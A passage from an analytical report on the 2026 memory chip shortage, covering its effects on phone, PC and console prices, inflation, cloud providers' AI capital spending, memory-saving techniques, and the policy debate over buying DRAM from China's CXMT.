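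Some estimates of memory's share of a phone's cost are higher. In July 2026, *Global Smartphone Shipments Fall 6.7% in Q2 2026* (Popal, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) put it at more than 65 percent for low-end phones, and *Budget smartphone market collapses under the weight of memory shortages* (Killian, 2026) put it at up to 64 percent. These estimates would fit phones in which memory was already about 30 percent of the cost before the shortage.

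The earlier laptop calculation, applied to a memory share of 54 percent, gives a price elasticity of demand of about −1.1, so phone makers should react strongly to further price rises. This may be one reason Counterpoint expected mobile DRAM prices to stay flat in the last quarter of 2026 while server DRAM prices rose. It still expected mobile DRAM prices to rise sharply in early 2027.

### A budget phone and a flagship

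Counterpoint estimates that parts costs rose 70 percent for low-end phones, 52 percent for mid-range phones and nearly 50 percent for premium phones in the year to the second quarter of 2026. The table applies the low-end and premium increases to two phones. The starting costs and prices are round numbers chosen for illustration.

| | Budget phone | Flagship |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale price | $130 | $1,000 |
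| Parts cost, mid-2025 | $100 | $500 |
| Parts cost, mid-2026 | $170 | $750 |
| Margin over parts, mid-2025 | $30 | $500 |
| Margin over parts, mid-2026, at the old price | −$40 | $250 |
| Price increase needed to restore the margin in dollars | 54% | 25% |

If the maker of the budget phone kept its old price, it would lose $40 on each phone before paying for assembly, shipping and marketing. The maker of the flagship could absorb the whole increase and still have $250 left per phone.

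In March, Counterpoint Research's *Memory Price Surge Triggers Shifts in Smartphone BOM Structure* (2026) predicted that shop prices would rise around $30 for low-end phones and $150 to $200 for some flagships. An extra $30 would cover less than half of the $70 increase in the example. Mobile memory prices then rose more than 80 percent in the second quarter, so many cheap phones were no longer worth making.

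At the expensive end of the market, Counterpoint estimated that the parts of a 1 TB iPhone 18 Pro Max would cost nearly $300 more than those of its predecessor. That is 19 percent of the $1,599 Apple charged for the 1 TB iPhone 17 Pro Max in the United States. Memory is the largest part of the increase, but a new processor also contributed, while displays became cheaper, according to 王's *iPhone 18 Pro Max 物料成本恐激增近 300 美元！高容量記憶體與 2 奈米晶片成本最昂貴* (2026). iClarified's *iPhone 18 Pro Bill of Materials Jumps 38% as Memory Costs Dominate* (2026) reported that Apple might accept lower margins to limit price increases.

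### Why shop prices rose months later

A phone in a shop contains memory that its maker bought months earlier. If the maker holds eight weeks of chips, takes four weeks to build and ship the phone, and the shop holds six weeks of stock, a higher chip price takes about 18 weeks to reach the buyer. Makers can delay the increase further by accepting lower profits.

Phone shipments followed the same pattern. Memory contract prices rose fastest in the first half of 2026, but shipments fell only 5.5 percent in the first quarter, according to TechInsights' *Preliminary Q1 2026 Smartphone Shipments* (2026), and 6.7 percent in the second, according to IDC. In the third quarter they fell 22 percent, the largest year-over-year drop IDC has recorded for any quarter. Counterpoint estimated a 20 percent fall, to the lowest third-quarter level since 2012 (Rojas, *Memory chip costs drive smartphone shipments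 to 14-year low*, 2026).

Francisco Jeronimo of IDC said in October that the pressure was moving from phone makers to consumers, many of whom were keeping their old phones longer. Early buying had also delayed the fall in shipments. Apple's record second-quarter shipments came partly from customers who expected prices to rise.

### Higher prices, weaker specifications and fewer models

Large device makers have mostly raised prices. Apple raised them on its MacBooks, iPads, HomePods, Apple TV box, Mac Studio and Vision Pro headset. Burke and colleagues report that Tim Cook compared memory pricing to "a 100-year flood" on his last earnings call as chief executive. Amazon raised the prices of several Echo speakers, Kindles, Fire TV devices and eero routers.

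Other makers have kept prices down by making worse products. MacTech (2026) reported in February that Counterpoint had found phone makers downgrading cameras, screens and audio, and that some entry-level models were going back to less DRAM. By July, mid-range phones were also getting weaker processors. Many Chinese brands repackaged older models or used 4G versions to keep selling phones for under $200, according to Popal and colleagues. Some smaller phone makers were already considering recycled memory by November 2025.

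These savings do little for the cheapest phones. Makers shipped 173 million phones priced below $100 in 2025, but shipments of these phones in the second quarter of 2026 were down almost 60 percent on a year earlier, according to *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026). Makers were dropping low-end models and moving to more expensive ones.

### What memory costs in the shops

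Memory kits have risen more in price than finished devices because they contain little besides memory. The hardware site 3D Center's index of German DDR5 retail prices, which sets July 2025 at 100, rose from 445 in July 2026 to 486 in August, according to TrendForce's *Germany DDR5 Prices Near 5X YoY in August* (2026). That is an increase of 386 percent in 13 months. Burke and colleagues at the American outlet Gamers Nexus averaged the prices of selected product listings in September 2026 and compared them with a year earlier.

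| Sample | Product | Period | Price multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Center index, Germany | DDR5 kits | July 2025 to August 2026 | 4.9 |
| Gamers Nexus listings | 32GB DDR5 kits | September 2025 to September 2026 | 4.6 |
| Gamers Nexus listings | 32GB DDR4 kits | September 2025 to September 2026 | 3.9 |
| Gamers Nexus listings | 2TB SATA SSDs | September 2025 to September 2026 | 2.8 |
| Gamers Nexus listings | 2TB NVMe SSDs | September 2025 to September 2026 | 2.4 |

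Both DDR5 results are slightly below the 5.5-fold rise in the chip's contract price, probably because the other costs in a retail price rose less.

Prices for large memory kits rose more. Burke and colleagues found that a common type of 64GB DDR5 kit had gone from $240 to between $1,300 and $1,400, or 5.4 to 5.8 times its earlier price. They also reported a 254 percent increase for a 4TB Samsung SSD, but the prices they gave, $390 in 2024 and $1,100 in September 2026, amount to a 182 percent increase.

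A price survey by AKIBA PC Hotline! found that the lowest price in Japan for a 128GB DDR5 kit (two 64GB modules) was ¥299,800 in early August, up ¥27,220, or 10 percent, from the previous survey. Some smaller kits became cheaper, so prices did not rise across the whole Japanese market.

The American figures in TrendForce's report are harder to interpret because they compare a price range with a minimum. Standard 32GB DDR5 kits cost $100 to $200 in October 2025 and later started at about $350. That minimum is about 1.75 to 3.5 times the earlier prices, and the typical increase may be larger.

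Shoppers have also lost Crucial, the Micron consumer brand that had sold memory modules and SSDs for 29 years. Micron announced in December 2025 that it would close the business, and planned to ship Crucial products until February 2026. It said the decision would improve supply for larger customers in faster-growing markets. Micron still sells memory to PC and phone makers, so the closure did not reduce world output, but it left home users and small computer shops more dependent on independent module makers.

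### Fewer phones at higher average prices

IDC's widely quoted forecast that phone shipments would fall 16.7 percent in 2026 is out of date. IDC made it in August, when it also predicted that the average phone price would rise 27.6 percent to $581. The table shows how expectations changed.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Phone shipments in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint, in Wccftech | 2025 | −2.6% |
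| IDC | Spring 2026 | −13.9% |
| IDC | August 2026 | −16.7% |
| IDC | December 2026 | −14.0% |

In July, phone makers were more optimistic and thought smartphone shipments might fall by less than 10 percent in 2026, Wang (2026) reported in *Memory price surge may soften 2026 smartphone shipment declines*. The third-quarter results make that very unlikely.

In December, IDC raised its forecast for 2026 phone shipments to 1.09 billion and cut its 2027 forecast to 953 million, which would be the first annual total below a billion since 2012, according to 快科技's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026). The 2027 figure is 72 million lower than in IDC's August forecast. IDC had noted in October that some makers were increasing production because they expected supplies to tighten, so part of the 2026 increase may be phones built early for sale in 2027.

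IDC now expects the average phone price to rise 28.7 percent in 2026 and a further 16.5 percent in 2027, to $682, according to *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026). Much of the increase comes from the loss of cheap phones. Phones under $200 made up 42 percent of shipments in 2025 (533 million of 1.27 billion), and IDC expects them to make up 19 percent in 2027 (180 million of 953 million).

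IDC forecasts that the average phone price will rise 50 percent from 2025 to 2027, and a rough calculation suggests that more than half of that rise could come from the falling share of phones under $200. The average phone cost about $455 in 2025. If phones under $200 averaged $130, the others must have averaged about $690. With the 2027 mix and no change in either group's average, the overall average would be $585, an increase of 29 percent. This probably overstates the effect of the mix, because some phones leave the under-$200 group only because their prices have risen.

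A buyer replacing a phone with a similar model may therefore see a smaller increase than the average. IDC expects every major brand to raise prices by 10 to 30 percent. Buyers who can spend only $100 may find no phone they can afford.

### PCs, game consoles and cars

IDC expects PC makers to ship 255 million computers in 2026, 13.9 percent fewer than in 2025, and 227 million in 2027. It expects prices to rise 15.7 percent in 2027. As with phones, the cost of memory is driving cheap models off the market, according to *Think PC prices are bad now?* (Hunt, 2026). IDC advises people who need an ordinary laptop to buy one during the 2026 holiday season, when some with 16 GB of memory still cost less than $500.

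Console makers cannot reduce the memory in an existing console, because developers write games for a fixed amount. On August 1, 2026, Microsoft raised Xbox prices worldwide by $100 for models with 512 GB of storage and $150 for 1 TB models. It also said it would discontinue the 2 TB model. Sony raised PlayStation 5 prices twice within a year, and Nintendo raised the price of the Switch 2.

Microsoft said its console memory and storage costs had risen more than 2.5-fold and would double again by the fall of 2027. Market forecasts for 2027 do not show another doubling, but Microsoft may have cheaper contracts that will run out. That would also explain why its costs had risen less than market prices.

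Cars need memory for their screens, cameras and driver-assistance systems, and Consumer Reports' *Why Are Prices for Cars and Tech Suddenly Spiking?* lists them among the products that AI demand has made more expensive. The direct effect on car prices should be small. If a $50,000 car contains $100 of memory and the price of that memory rises to 4.5 times its earlier level, the car costs $350 more to build, or 0.7 percent of its price. A missing chip is a bigger risk for carmakers, because it can stop them from finishing a car. Makers of medical equipment face the same risk, and Burke and colleagues quote a TechInsights executive's warning that some MRI machines might not get made.

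### The effect on inflation

The shortage is visible in official US consumer price data. Prices for computer software and accessories rose by a record 14.5 percent in the year to May 2026, according to The Business Times' *AI boom drives memory chip prices to ‘insane’ levels in US* (2026). The category includes software as well as flash drives, so it measures memory costs only loosely.

Prices for video and information processing equipment were up 12.2 percent through July, whereas they fell by 6.5 percent a year between 2015 and 2019. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis estimated in August that AI demand for hardware had added about 0.4 percentage points to US inflation, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 points from tariffs, according to The News International's *AI hardware demand adds 0.4% to US inflation* (2026).

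The estimate is plausible. If the equipment would otherwise have kept getting cheaper at the old rate, its prices were rising about 19 percentage points faster than normal. At that pace, a category that makes up only about 2 percent of consumer spending could add 0.4 points. But some of the difference comes from tariffs, and AI companies also compete for processors and other parts, so memory alone probably added less.

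Computer and peripheral prices continued to rise, at an annualized rate of 25 percent in the three months to October, and smartphone prices had a record increase, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Computer and Peripheral Prices Rise at a 25% Annualized Pace* (2026). Computer and peripheral prices would rise 25 percent if that pace lasted a year, but the actual increase over the three months was about 5.7 percent.

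### Who has been protected, and who has not

Apple and Samsung have done better than most phone makers because they secured supplies early and sell more expensive phones. In the second quarter of 2026, Apple's shipments rose 15 percent from a year earlier and Samsung's rose 8 percent, while Xiaomi's fell 26 percent, vivo's 19 percent and OPPO's 17.5 percent. Huawei's shipments rose 21 percent because it held its prices steady in China while competitors raised theirs.

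Expensive phones also became relatively better value as mid-range prices rose. Phones with a wholesale price of $600 or more made up a record 29 percent of sales in the first half of 2026, up from 25 percent a year earlier (Keverenge, 2026, *Flagship phones are a better deal than mid-rangers in 2026*). But supply contracts do not keep costs down completely, as Apple's price increases show.

Companies that buy memory on the open market have much less protection. Shipments at Transsion, whose brands are popular in Africa, fell 15.8 percent in the first quarter of 2026, before most of the price increases had reached shops. TechInsights attributes the fall partly to open-market DRAM prices and partly to Transsion's reliance on phones under $200.

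Small businesses and hobbyists pay retail prices or buy from resellers. In September, 512 GB of server memory that once cost $4,200 was being offered for almost $24,000, according to Burke and colleagues. They write that some small firms can no longer afford to upgrade their servers and have to rent computing from cloud providers, whose orders helped cause the shortage. Others repair the equipment they have. A computer repair shop in Massachusetts reported more business in October, according to CBS News' *Ridiculously expensive*.

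Schools are also exposed because they buy many cheap laptops on fixed budgets. If prices rise in 2027 as IDC forecasts, a budget that bought 1,000 laptops in 2026 would buy about 864.

The effect is worst in poorer countries, where cheap phones make up more of the market. In August IDC forecast that phone shipments in emerging markets would fall by more than 20 percent in 2026. Buyers in countries such as the United States and Britain can often buy an expensive phone with long-term, interest-free financing, which is less common elsewhere.

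## What has it done to the cost of building AI?

Memory probably accounts for between a third and a half of the large cloud providers' capital spending in 2026, up from about 8 percent in 2024. These companies are still adding AI computing capacity quickly despite the cost, though not as quickly as they would like. Smaller developers and universities have less money and weaker contracts, so they get less computing for what they spend.

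### What TrendForce's estimate includes

Capital spending, or capex, is money spent on things that last for years, which for a cloud provider are mostly servers, networks, buildings and power equipment. On August 25, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that DRAM and flash together would take 47 percent of the major cloud providers' capex in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. It forecast that their total capex would grow by 98 percent in 2026 and by another 50 percent in 2027.

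TrendForce does not say whether its estimate includes memory inside the AI systems that cloud providers buy ready-made, but it almost certainly does. TrendForce names HBM prices as a main reason for the rising share, and cloud providers mostly get HBM as part of a finished chip.

It is less clear how TrendForce values that memory. Nvidia pays much less for DRAM than cloud providers do, according to an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis that DigitalToday reported. Valuing the memory in an Nvidia rack at Nvidia's cost would therefore give a smaller share than valuing it at the market price.

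### Comparing the estimate with memory sales

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. TrendForce's total covers more companies. *TrendForce Predicts Memory Will Consume 68% of Major CSP CapEx by 2027*, an online summary, gives that total as $92.2 billion for 2026 and $138.3 billion for 2027. These figures are evidently ten times too small, because the four American companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter alone, so the table uses corrected totals.

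It uses the May forecast of total memory sales in TrendForce's *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026) and the higher December forecast from WSTS.

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' capex | $922 billion | $1,383 billion |
| Memory's share, as estimated by TrendForce | 47% | 68% |
| Implied spending on memory | $433 billion | $940 billion |
| As a share of all memory sales, TrendForce forecast | 49% | 73% |
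| As a share of all memory sales, WSTS forecast | 42% | Up to 63% |

The 2026 estimate passes this test. Micron earned 63 percent of its revenue from data centers in the summer of 2026. If that share held across the industry, the major cloud providers would buy about 70 percent of all data center memory, and smaller cloud companies and businesses with their own servers would buy the rest. If memory were only 30 percent of the major providers' capex, they would buy less than half, which seems low for the companies building most of the data centers.

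The 2027 estimate is much harder to believe. If capex were 100 in 2026, with 47 for memory and 53 for everything else, it would be 150 in 2027, with 102 for memory and 48 for everything else. Cloud providers would spend 9 percent less on processors, networks, buildings and power. Yet TrendForce expects 27 percent more server DRAM and HBM that year, and thinks memory costs will give Nvidia a reason to raise its prices.

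The forecast also depends on another large price increase. If spending on memory rises from 47 to 102 and the volume grows by 27 percent, the average price has to rise by 71 percent. If conventional DRAM stayed at the price forecast for the last quarter of 2026, its average price in 2027 would be only about 27 percent higher than in 2026, and flash prices may fall. Much of the increase would therefore have to come from HBM, whose price TrendForce expects to rise by 70 to 140 percent.

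### Lower estimates

Most other estimates of memory's share of spending in 2026 are close to 30 percent. SemiAnalysis put memory at about 30 percent of the largest cloud providers' capital spending, up from 8 percent in 2023 and 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory will consume 30% of hyperscaler AI data center spending this year* (2026). The bank MUFG's *Chart of the Day* (2026) put the share at roughly a third in May. Deloitte's *Why memory chip crunch is greater than expected* cites a projection of 30 percent of data center investment in 2026 and 36 percent in 2027.

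These estimates may have been too low by August because they are older. SemiAnalysis published its 30 percent figure in late February. In May, TrendForce raised its forecast of 2026 memory sales from $551.6 billion to $889.3 billion, or by 61 percent. The effect of a price rise on memory's share is:

New share = old share × price multiple ÷ (1 − old share + old share × price multiple)

If memory costs 61 percent more and nothing else changes, its share of spending rises from 30 percent to 41 percent. Higher prices cannot explain the whole increase in that share since 2024. By the same calculation, a 4.5-fold price rise would lift the share from 8 percent to 28 percent, and reaching 47 percent would take a tenfold rise. Cloud providers must also be buying more memory relative to other equipment.

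Spending on Nvidia's products suggests that memory's share of investment is below 47 percent. The five largest cloud operators paid Nvidia 26.8 cents of every dollar they invested in the June quarter, according to *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia* (Chen, 2026). Wallstreetcn's *SemiAnalysis：在英伟达系统中的内存支出占比到2026年底将超过30%* reports that SemiAnalysis expected memory to exceed 30 percent of spending on Nvidia systems by the end of 2026. At 30 percent, memory in those systems would account for about 8 cents of each dollar invested. To reach 47 cents, memory would also have to account for more than half of the spending that doesn't go to Nvidia, including buildings and power.

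Memory's share of the cost of individual machines suggests the same conclusion for 2027. Contrary Research put DRAM at nearly 50 percent of the hardware cost of non-AI servers, and Deloitte put memory at about a quarter of the parts cost of high-end AI racks. If memory prices then doubled, those shares would rise to about 67 and 40 percent. An average of 68 percent across all capex would be higher than either.

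The research group Epoch AI found that HBM's share of the cost of an AI chip's components rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025. The latter figure, often quoted as nearly two thirds, excludes the chip designer's profit and the cost of the rest of the server and the data center. HBM for the four main American chip designers cost about $32 billion in 2025, or about 7 percent of the cloud providers' capex that year (about $466 billion, working back from TrendForce's growth rate).

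### What the cloud providers said

In April 2026 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that higher component prices accounted for about $25 billion of roughly $190 billion in planned capital spending, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft forced to up AI spending by USD25 billion*. That is 13 percent, but it includes only the extra cost, and for all components. If the whole increase came from memory, and memory cost twice what Microsoft had planned to pay, the company would be spending $50 billion on memory, or 26 percent of the total. Memory could make up 47 percent of the total only if it cost about 39 percent more than planned, which is possible, since Microsoft may have had contracts at older prices.

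Meta raised its 2026 capital spending range by $10 billion and also blamed component prices, according to *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (2026).

Accounting changes can also alter memory's share of capex, even when purchases stay the same. CFO Dive reported that by July Microsoft had lowered its capex forecast to about $175 billion, mainly because it would classify more data center leases as operating leases, which do not count as capex. The same $50 billion of memory would then be 29 percent of the total instead of 26 percent.

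### Does memory limit how much AI capacity companies can build?

Higher memory prices make each server more expensive, while a physical shortage of memory chips prevents some servers from being built at any price.

AI capacity has grown quickly throughout the memory shortage. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. In 2023 it grew sixfold. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, also report signs of a further slowdown since then, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a gap between chip generations. Capacity to run AI agents grew even faster, 4.6-fold in a year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

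Fast growth does not rule out a bottleneck, since buyers may have wanted even more. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites the rental price of Nvidia's H100 as evidence that chips are scarce. Older chips normally get cheaper to rent as better ones appear, but in the spring of 2026 the H100, sold since 2023, cost more to rent than it had several years earlier.

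Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) concludes that memory became the bottleneck in AI chip production during 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to remain one through 2027. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 percent of the world's HBM (by value) and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor wafers. These companies could have bought more wafers by outbidding phone makers, but almost no HBM was left to buy.

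By May 2026, CNAS considered processor wafers as scarce as memory. It quotes TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, as saying that his company's wafer supply was the bottleneck. Analysts also reportedly cut their 2026 forecast for Google's chip production from four million to three million because of a shortage of packaging capacity, which more HBM would not have done much to fix.

Micron and SK hynix benefit when customers expect a long shortage, because customers are then more willing to sign long contracts, so their statements about memory deserve caution. Meta's decision to keep older data centers running longer than planned is better evidence of the shortage, because old servers cost more to run for the same work. Meta said it could not buy new servers fast enough to keep up with demand.

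Memory could become a tighter limit in 2027. If the supply of server DRAM and HBM grows by 27 percent, as TrendForce forecasts, and sales of AI computing power keep growing 2.5-fold a year, there will be about half as much memory for each unit of computing power. AI systems could also take memory from ordinary servers, but agents need those servers too. Chip designers have already begun to reduce memory relative to computing power. Nvidia's Rubin has the same 288 GB of HBM as the B300 before it, but far more computing power.

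Money may also become a limit. The combined capex of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Companies can borrow the difference for a while, but once they reach a limit, spending more on memory leaves less for other equipment, and higher prices reduce the number of servers they can buy. In July TrendForce named this as a key uncertainty for 2027.

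### How developers use less memory

Developers can reduce both the weights and the key-value cache, the two things that fill an AI chip's memory.

**Lower-precision weights.** Quantization, or rounding each of a model's weights from 16 bits to 8 or 4, reduces the memory they need by half or three quarters. *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (Kurtic et al., 2025) tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 models. Rounding to an 8-bit floating-point format caused essentially no loss of accuracy, while a simpler 8-bit integer format reduced accuracy by 1 to 3 percent. Storing only the weights at 4 bits did about as well as the 8-bit integer format.

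**A smaller or shared cache.** Software can shrink the cache by deleting the keys and values that a model is least likely to need, but the user's next question may depend on something already deleted. KVzip, a method that Kim and colleagues published in 2025, measures how much each entry helps the model reconstruct the original text and keeps the most useful ones. It shrank the cache to between a third and a quarter of its size with negligible loss on tests of question answering, retrieval, reasoning and code. Requests that have text in common can also share the cache for that text, with no loss of quality.

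A model with **sparse attention** compares each new token with a small selection of the earlier ones. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, selects 2,048 tokens, or 1.6 percent of a 128,000-token context, though a small additional component still scans the whole context to choose them. In DeepSeek's tests, the model matched its predecessor's score of 85.0 on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, but scored 19.8 on the harder Humanity's Last Exam, down from its predecessor's 21.7.

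Sparse attention saves bandwidth more than space. The system still has to store the whole cache, because the next token may need different parts of it. But it can keep most of the cache in cheaper memory and fetch only the selected parts. This eases demand for HBM but adds to demand for ordinary DRAM and SSDs. SemiAnalysis reports that operators already move the caches of long agent sessions to both.

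The method that helps most depends on the context length. The table uses the earlier example of a chip with 288 GB of memory running a 70-billion-weight model, with an uncompressed cache of 33 GB per user.

| Method | Memory left for caches | Users with 100,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights, full cache | 218 GB | 6 |
| 4-bit weights, full cache | 253 GB | 7 |
| 8-bit weights, cache cut to a third | 218 GB | 19 |
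| 4-bit weights, cache cut to a third | 253 GB | 23 |

Halving the memory used by the weights makes room for only one more user here, while compressing the cache makes room for thirteen. Quantizing the weights matters more when prompts are short and users are few, because the weights then take up most of the memory.

### Do the savings reduce demand?

Efficiency gains have not so far reduced AI's demand for memory. CNAS notes that AI models now use computing power more efficiently, but that growth in AI use has outweighed the savings. Economists call this a rebound effect. If a new method cuts the memory needed per token by two thirds, total demand for memory falls only if people use less than three times as many tokens as before. In May, TrendForce reported that heavy users of AI agents were consuming up to four times as many tokens as previously.

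Some of the savings go to longer contexts, as they did with GLM-5.2.

During a shortage, using memory more efficiently is even less likely to reduce the amount sold, because manufacturers can sell everything they make. A cloud provider that needs less memory per server can build more servers with what it saves. TrendForce expects that in 2027 some companies will put less DRAM in each server and less HBM in future AI chips, so that they can still install as many chips as planned. More efficient methods would still let the same memory serve more people, and they could lower prices if buyers became less willing to pay for extra capacity.

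The rebound depends on demand for AI services continuing to grow. If demand levelled off, the same methods would quickly reduce orders for memory, and a cloud provider with a five-year take-or-pay agreement would gain little from using less memory because it would still have to pay for the agreed amount.

### Which AI developers lose most?

The largest companies are the best protected from the shortage. CSIS argues that high prices are not a binding constraint for Nvidia and the big cloud providers, and that multiyear contracts make their supply more certain. According to CSIS, OpenAI reportedly reached agreements in 2025 for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, about 40 percent of world output, though it may never buy that many.

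Some large companies are more exposed than others. SemiAnalysis considers AMD more vulnerable to memory prices than Nvidia because AMD does not get Nvidia's discounts, DigitalToday reports. Developers that depend on rented or contracted computing can run short of it even with plenty of revenue. Anthropic, whose annualized revenue had reached $30 billion by April 2026, tightened peak-hour limits on its Claude models to manage demand, according to CNAS.

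Small AI companies usually rent their chips, so they pay for the shortage through higher rental prices, and they have fewer customers to spread the cost over. They can cut this cost by running smaller models or quantized ones, which store each weight in fewer bits. At 4 bits per weight, a 70-billion-weight model fits on one 80 GB chip instead of two. The cost of training a new model is harder to cut, because training needs more memory per weight.

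Universities are probably hurt most, because research grants do not grow when prices rise. At the prices Burke and colleagues found, a laboratory with $240,000 for server memory could once have equipped 57 machines with 512 GB each, but only 10 by September 2026.

Public programs are too small to make up for this. The National AI Research Resource, which gives American researchers access to computing power, received $30 million to continue through fiscal year 2026. CNAS calculates that private companies were investing about $23,000 in AI for every dollar the program received, and recommends that Congress increase its funding. More funding would help individual researchers compete for computing time, but it would not increase the supply of memory.

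## Is the shortage a national security problem?

The shortage has exposed an existing weakness in the United States' supply of DRAM, nearly all of which comes from a few companies with factories in East Asia. Most of the political argument in 2026, however, was about whether Apple and other American companies should buy memory from China's CXMT. For now, such purchases would not relieve the shortage or strengthen CXMT much, because the company already sells everything it makes, but they could help CXMT far more in the next slump.

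### The argument against buying from CXMT

In mid-August 2026, Apple, Dell and HP were evaluating memory from CXMT, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. Apple proposed to use the chips in products sold in China and had asked the US government to assure it that future sanctions would not cut off the supply. *The True Cost of Cheap Chips* (Akhter, 2026), published on August 13 in War on the Rocks, a website about defense and foreign policy, made a detailed case against such purchases.

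Akhter thinks the purchases would be dangerous even if every chip stayed in China and none had a security flaw. Apple tests components so strictly that other buyers would take its approval as proof of quality. Citi analysts wrote that Apple's interest alone was "a strong validation of CXMT's product reliability". New customers would help CXMT move into HBM, which it plans to make, according to its share prospectus. The next time memory prices collapsed, the Chinese government could cover CXMT's losses and keep paying for new factories, while competitors that must make a profit cut back. Each slump would give CXMT a larger share of the market, and in time China could use the world's dependence on its memory as leverage.

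He sees a precedent in Apple's reliance on Chinese factories. By 2015 Apple was investing $55 billion a year in its Chinese supply chain, and the Chinese government gained influence over the company. In 2018 Apple moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to a state-owned operator. In 2024 it removed Western messaging apps from its Chinese store on the day regulators ordered it to. Apple has since struggled to move assembly to India and Vietnam.

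Akhter wants the government to refuse Apple's request, put CXMT on the Entity List and help allies build factories faster. He is a lawyer at Microsoft who works on data center regulation, and he discloses that the company would benefit from cheaper memory. Microsoft would benefit from more allied production but not from keeping a supplier out of the market.

### What happened to earlier memory makers

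In 1995, ten companies had about 80 percent of the DRAM market. Hitachi, IBM, LG Electronics, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Texas Instruments later left it. Two other DRAM makers failed despite government help. Germany's Qimonda filed for insolvency in January 2009, a month after the state of Saxony, Qimonda's parent Infineon and a Portuguese bank agreed on a €325 million rescue. Japan put ¥30 billion of public money into Elpida, which went bankrupt less than three years later.

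China entered the industry on a large scale after 2014, when its government adopted a national plan for chips. A state-backed group tried and failed to buy Micron for $23 billion in 2015. The government then backed three new companies: YMTC in flash, and Fujian Jinhua and CXMT in DRAM. Akhter writes that private investors would not fund CXMT, so the city of Hefei did.

This history supports his claim that slumps decide which memory makers survive. It is weaker evidence that government money decides the outcome, because Qimonda and Elpida received some and still failed. He leaves out a better example, the rescue of Hynix in the early 2000s by Korean banks, several of them state-controlled. The United States judged the rescue an unfair subsidy and in 2003 imposed duties of about 44 percent on the company's DRAM. Hynix survived and, as SK hynix, is now the second-largest DRAM maker and a supplier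 the United States wants to rely on.

The Hynix case also suggests duties as another way to deal with subsidized memory. Unlike a place on the Entity List, duties raise the price of imports directly. But duties on chips and modules would do little about memory that arrives inside a finished phone or laptop.

### Could CXMT outlast its rivals?

CXMT has gone from heavy losses to very large profits in about a year. The table converts yuan at 6.7 to the dollar.

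| Period or event | Result |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Loss of $1.2 billion |
| January–September 2025 | Loss of 5.3 billion yuan ($0.8 billion) |
| January–March 2026 | Profit of 33 billion yuan ($4.9 billion) |
| January–September 2026 (company estimate) | Profit of 131–132.5 billion yuan ($19.6–19.8 billion) |
| Share sale, July 2026 | Up to 66.6 billion yuan ($9.9 billion) raised |

The estimate of CXMT's nine-month profit comes from *CXMT eyes nearly US$20 billion profit* (Li, 2026). The comparison with 2025 and the information on the share sale come from *中 CXMT, 3분기 매출 600%대 급증 전망…최대 4000억 자사주 매입* (곽, 2026). The estimated nine-month profit is about 16 times the company's 2024 loss. In October, CXMT's chairman proposed that the company spend 1 to 2 billion yuan buying back its own shares.

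The shortage has therefore already given CXMT much of the money that Akhter feared it would get from Western customers. Refusing Apple's request would not take that money away. *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage* (Wang, 2026) reports that these profits give the company more resources to expand into HBM and LPDDR6, the next generation of mobile DRAM.

Prices would have to fall very far before CXMT needed the state to cover its production costs. *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026) reports that CXMT's gross margin was 89.53 percent in the third quarter of 2026, so making the chips cost about 10.5 percent of revenue. If prices fell by 80 percent, to roughly their mid-2025 level, sales would still bring in almost twice that cost. The company would also have to pay for research, interest and new factories.

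CXMT's rivals have even more money. TechInsights forecasts that the three largest DRAM makers will earn $1.7 trillion in operating profit between 2026 and 2028, which would leave them much better prepared for a slump than Qimonda or Elpida was. CXMT is also at a technical disadvantage because US export controls keep it from buying extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. With its older machines, it needs about 30 percent more wafers for the same output, according to a cost analysis cited in MacRumors' *Apple's Bid to Use Chinese Chipmaker as Leverage Backfires* (2026).

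CXMT's higher costs would hurt it most when prices are low. Suppose a rival spends 100 to make a given amount of memory and CXMT spends 130. At a market price of 90, the rival loses 10 and CXMT loses 40. The Chinese government could cover CXMT's loss, but it would pay four times what the rival's shareholders lose on the same amount of memory.

Akhter's argument about investment is stronger than the one about survival. Commercial makers cut investment when prices fall, as they did in the 2023 slump. A company with patient state shareholders can keep building through a slump and have new capacity ready when prices recover. State-owned shareholders held more than 35 percent of CXMT before its share sale.

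### Why purchases would bring little relief or immediate harm

Akhter says Chinese customers have already taken all of CXMT's output, so buying from it would not ease the shortage. Other reports largely agree. *Apple's Bid to Source Memory From China's CXMT May Collapse* (Zafar, 2026) reported in June that Chinese phone makers would get first claim on CXMT's chips. By August, Huawei and Xiaomi had reserved most of its output under long-term contracts at high prices, according to MacRumors. CXMT's chief executive said in November that the company had signed long-term agreements with several major customers, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026).

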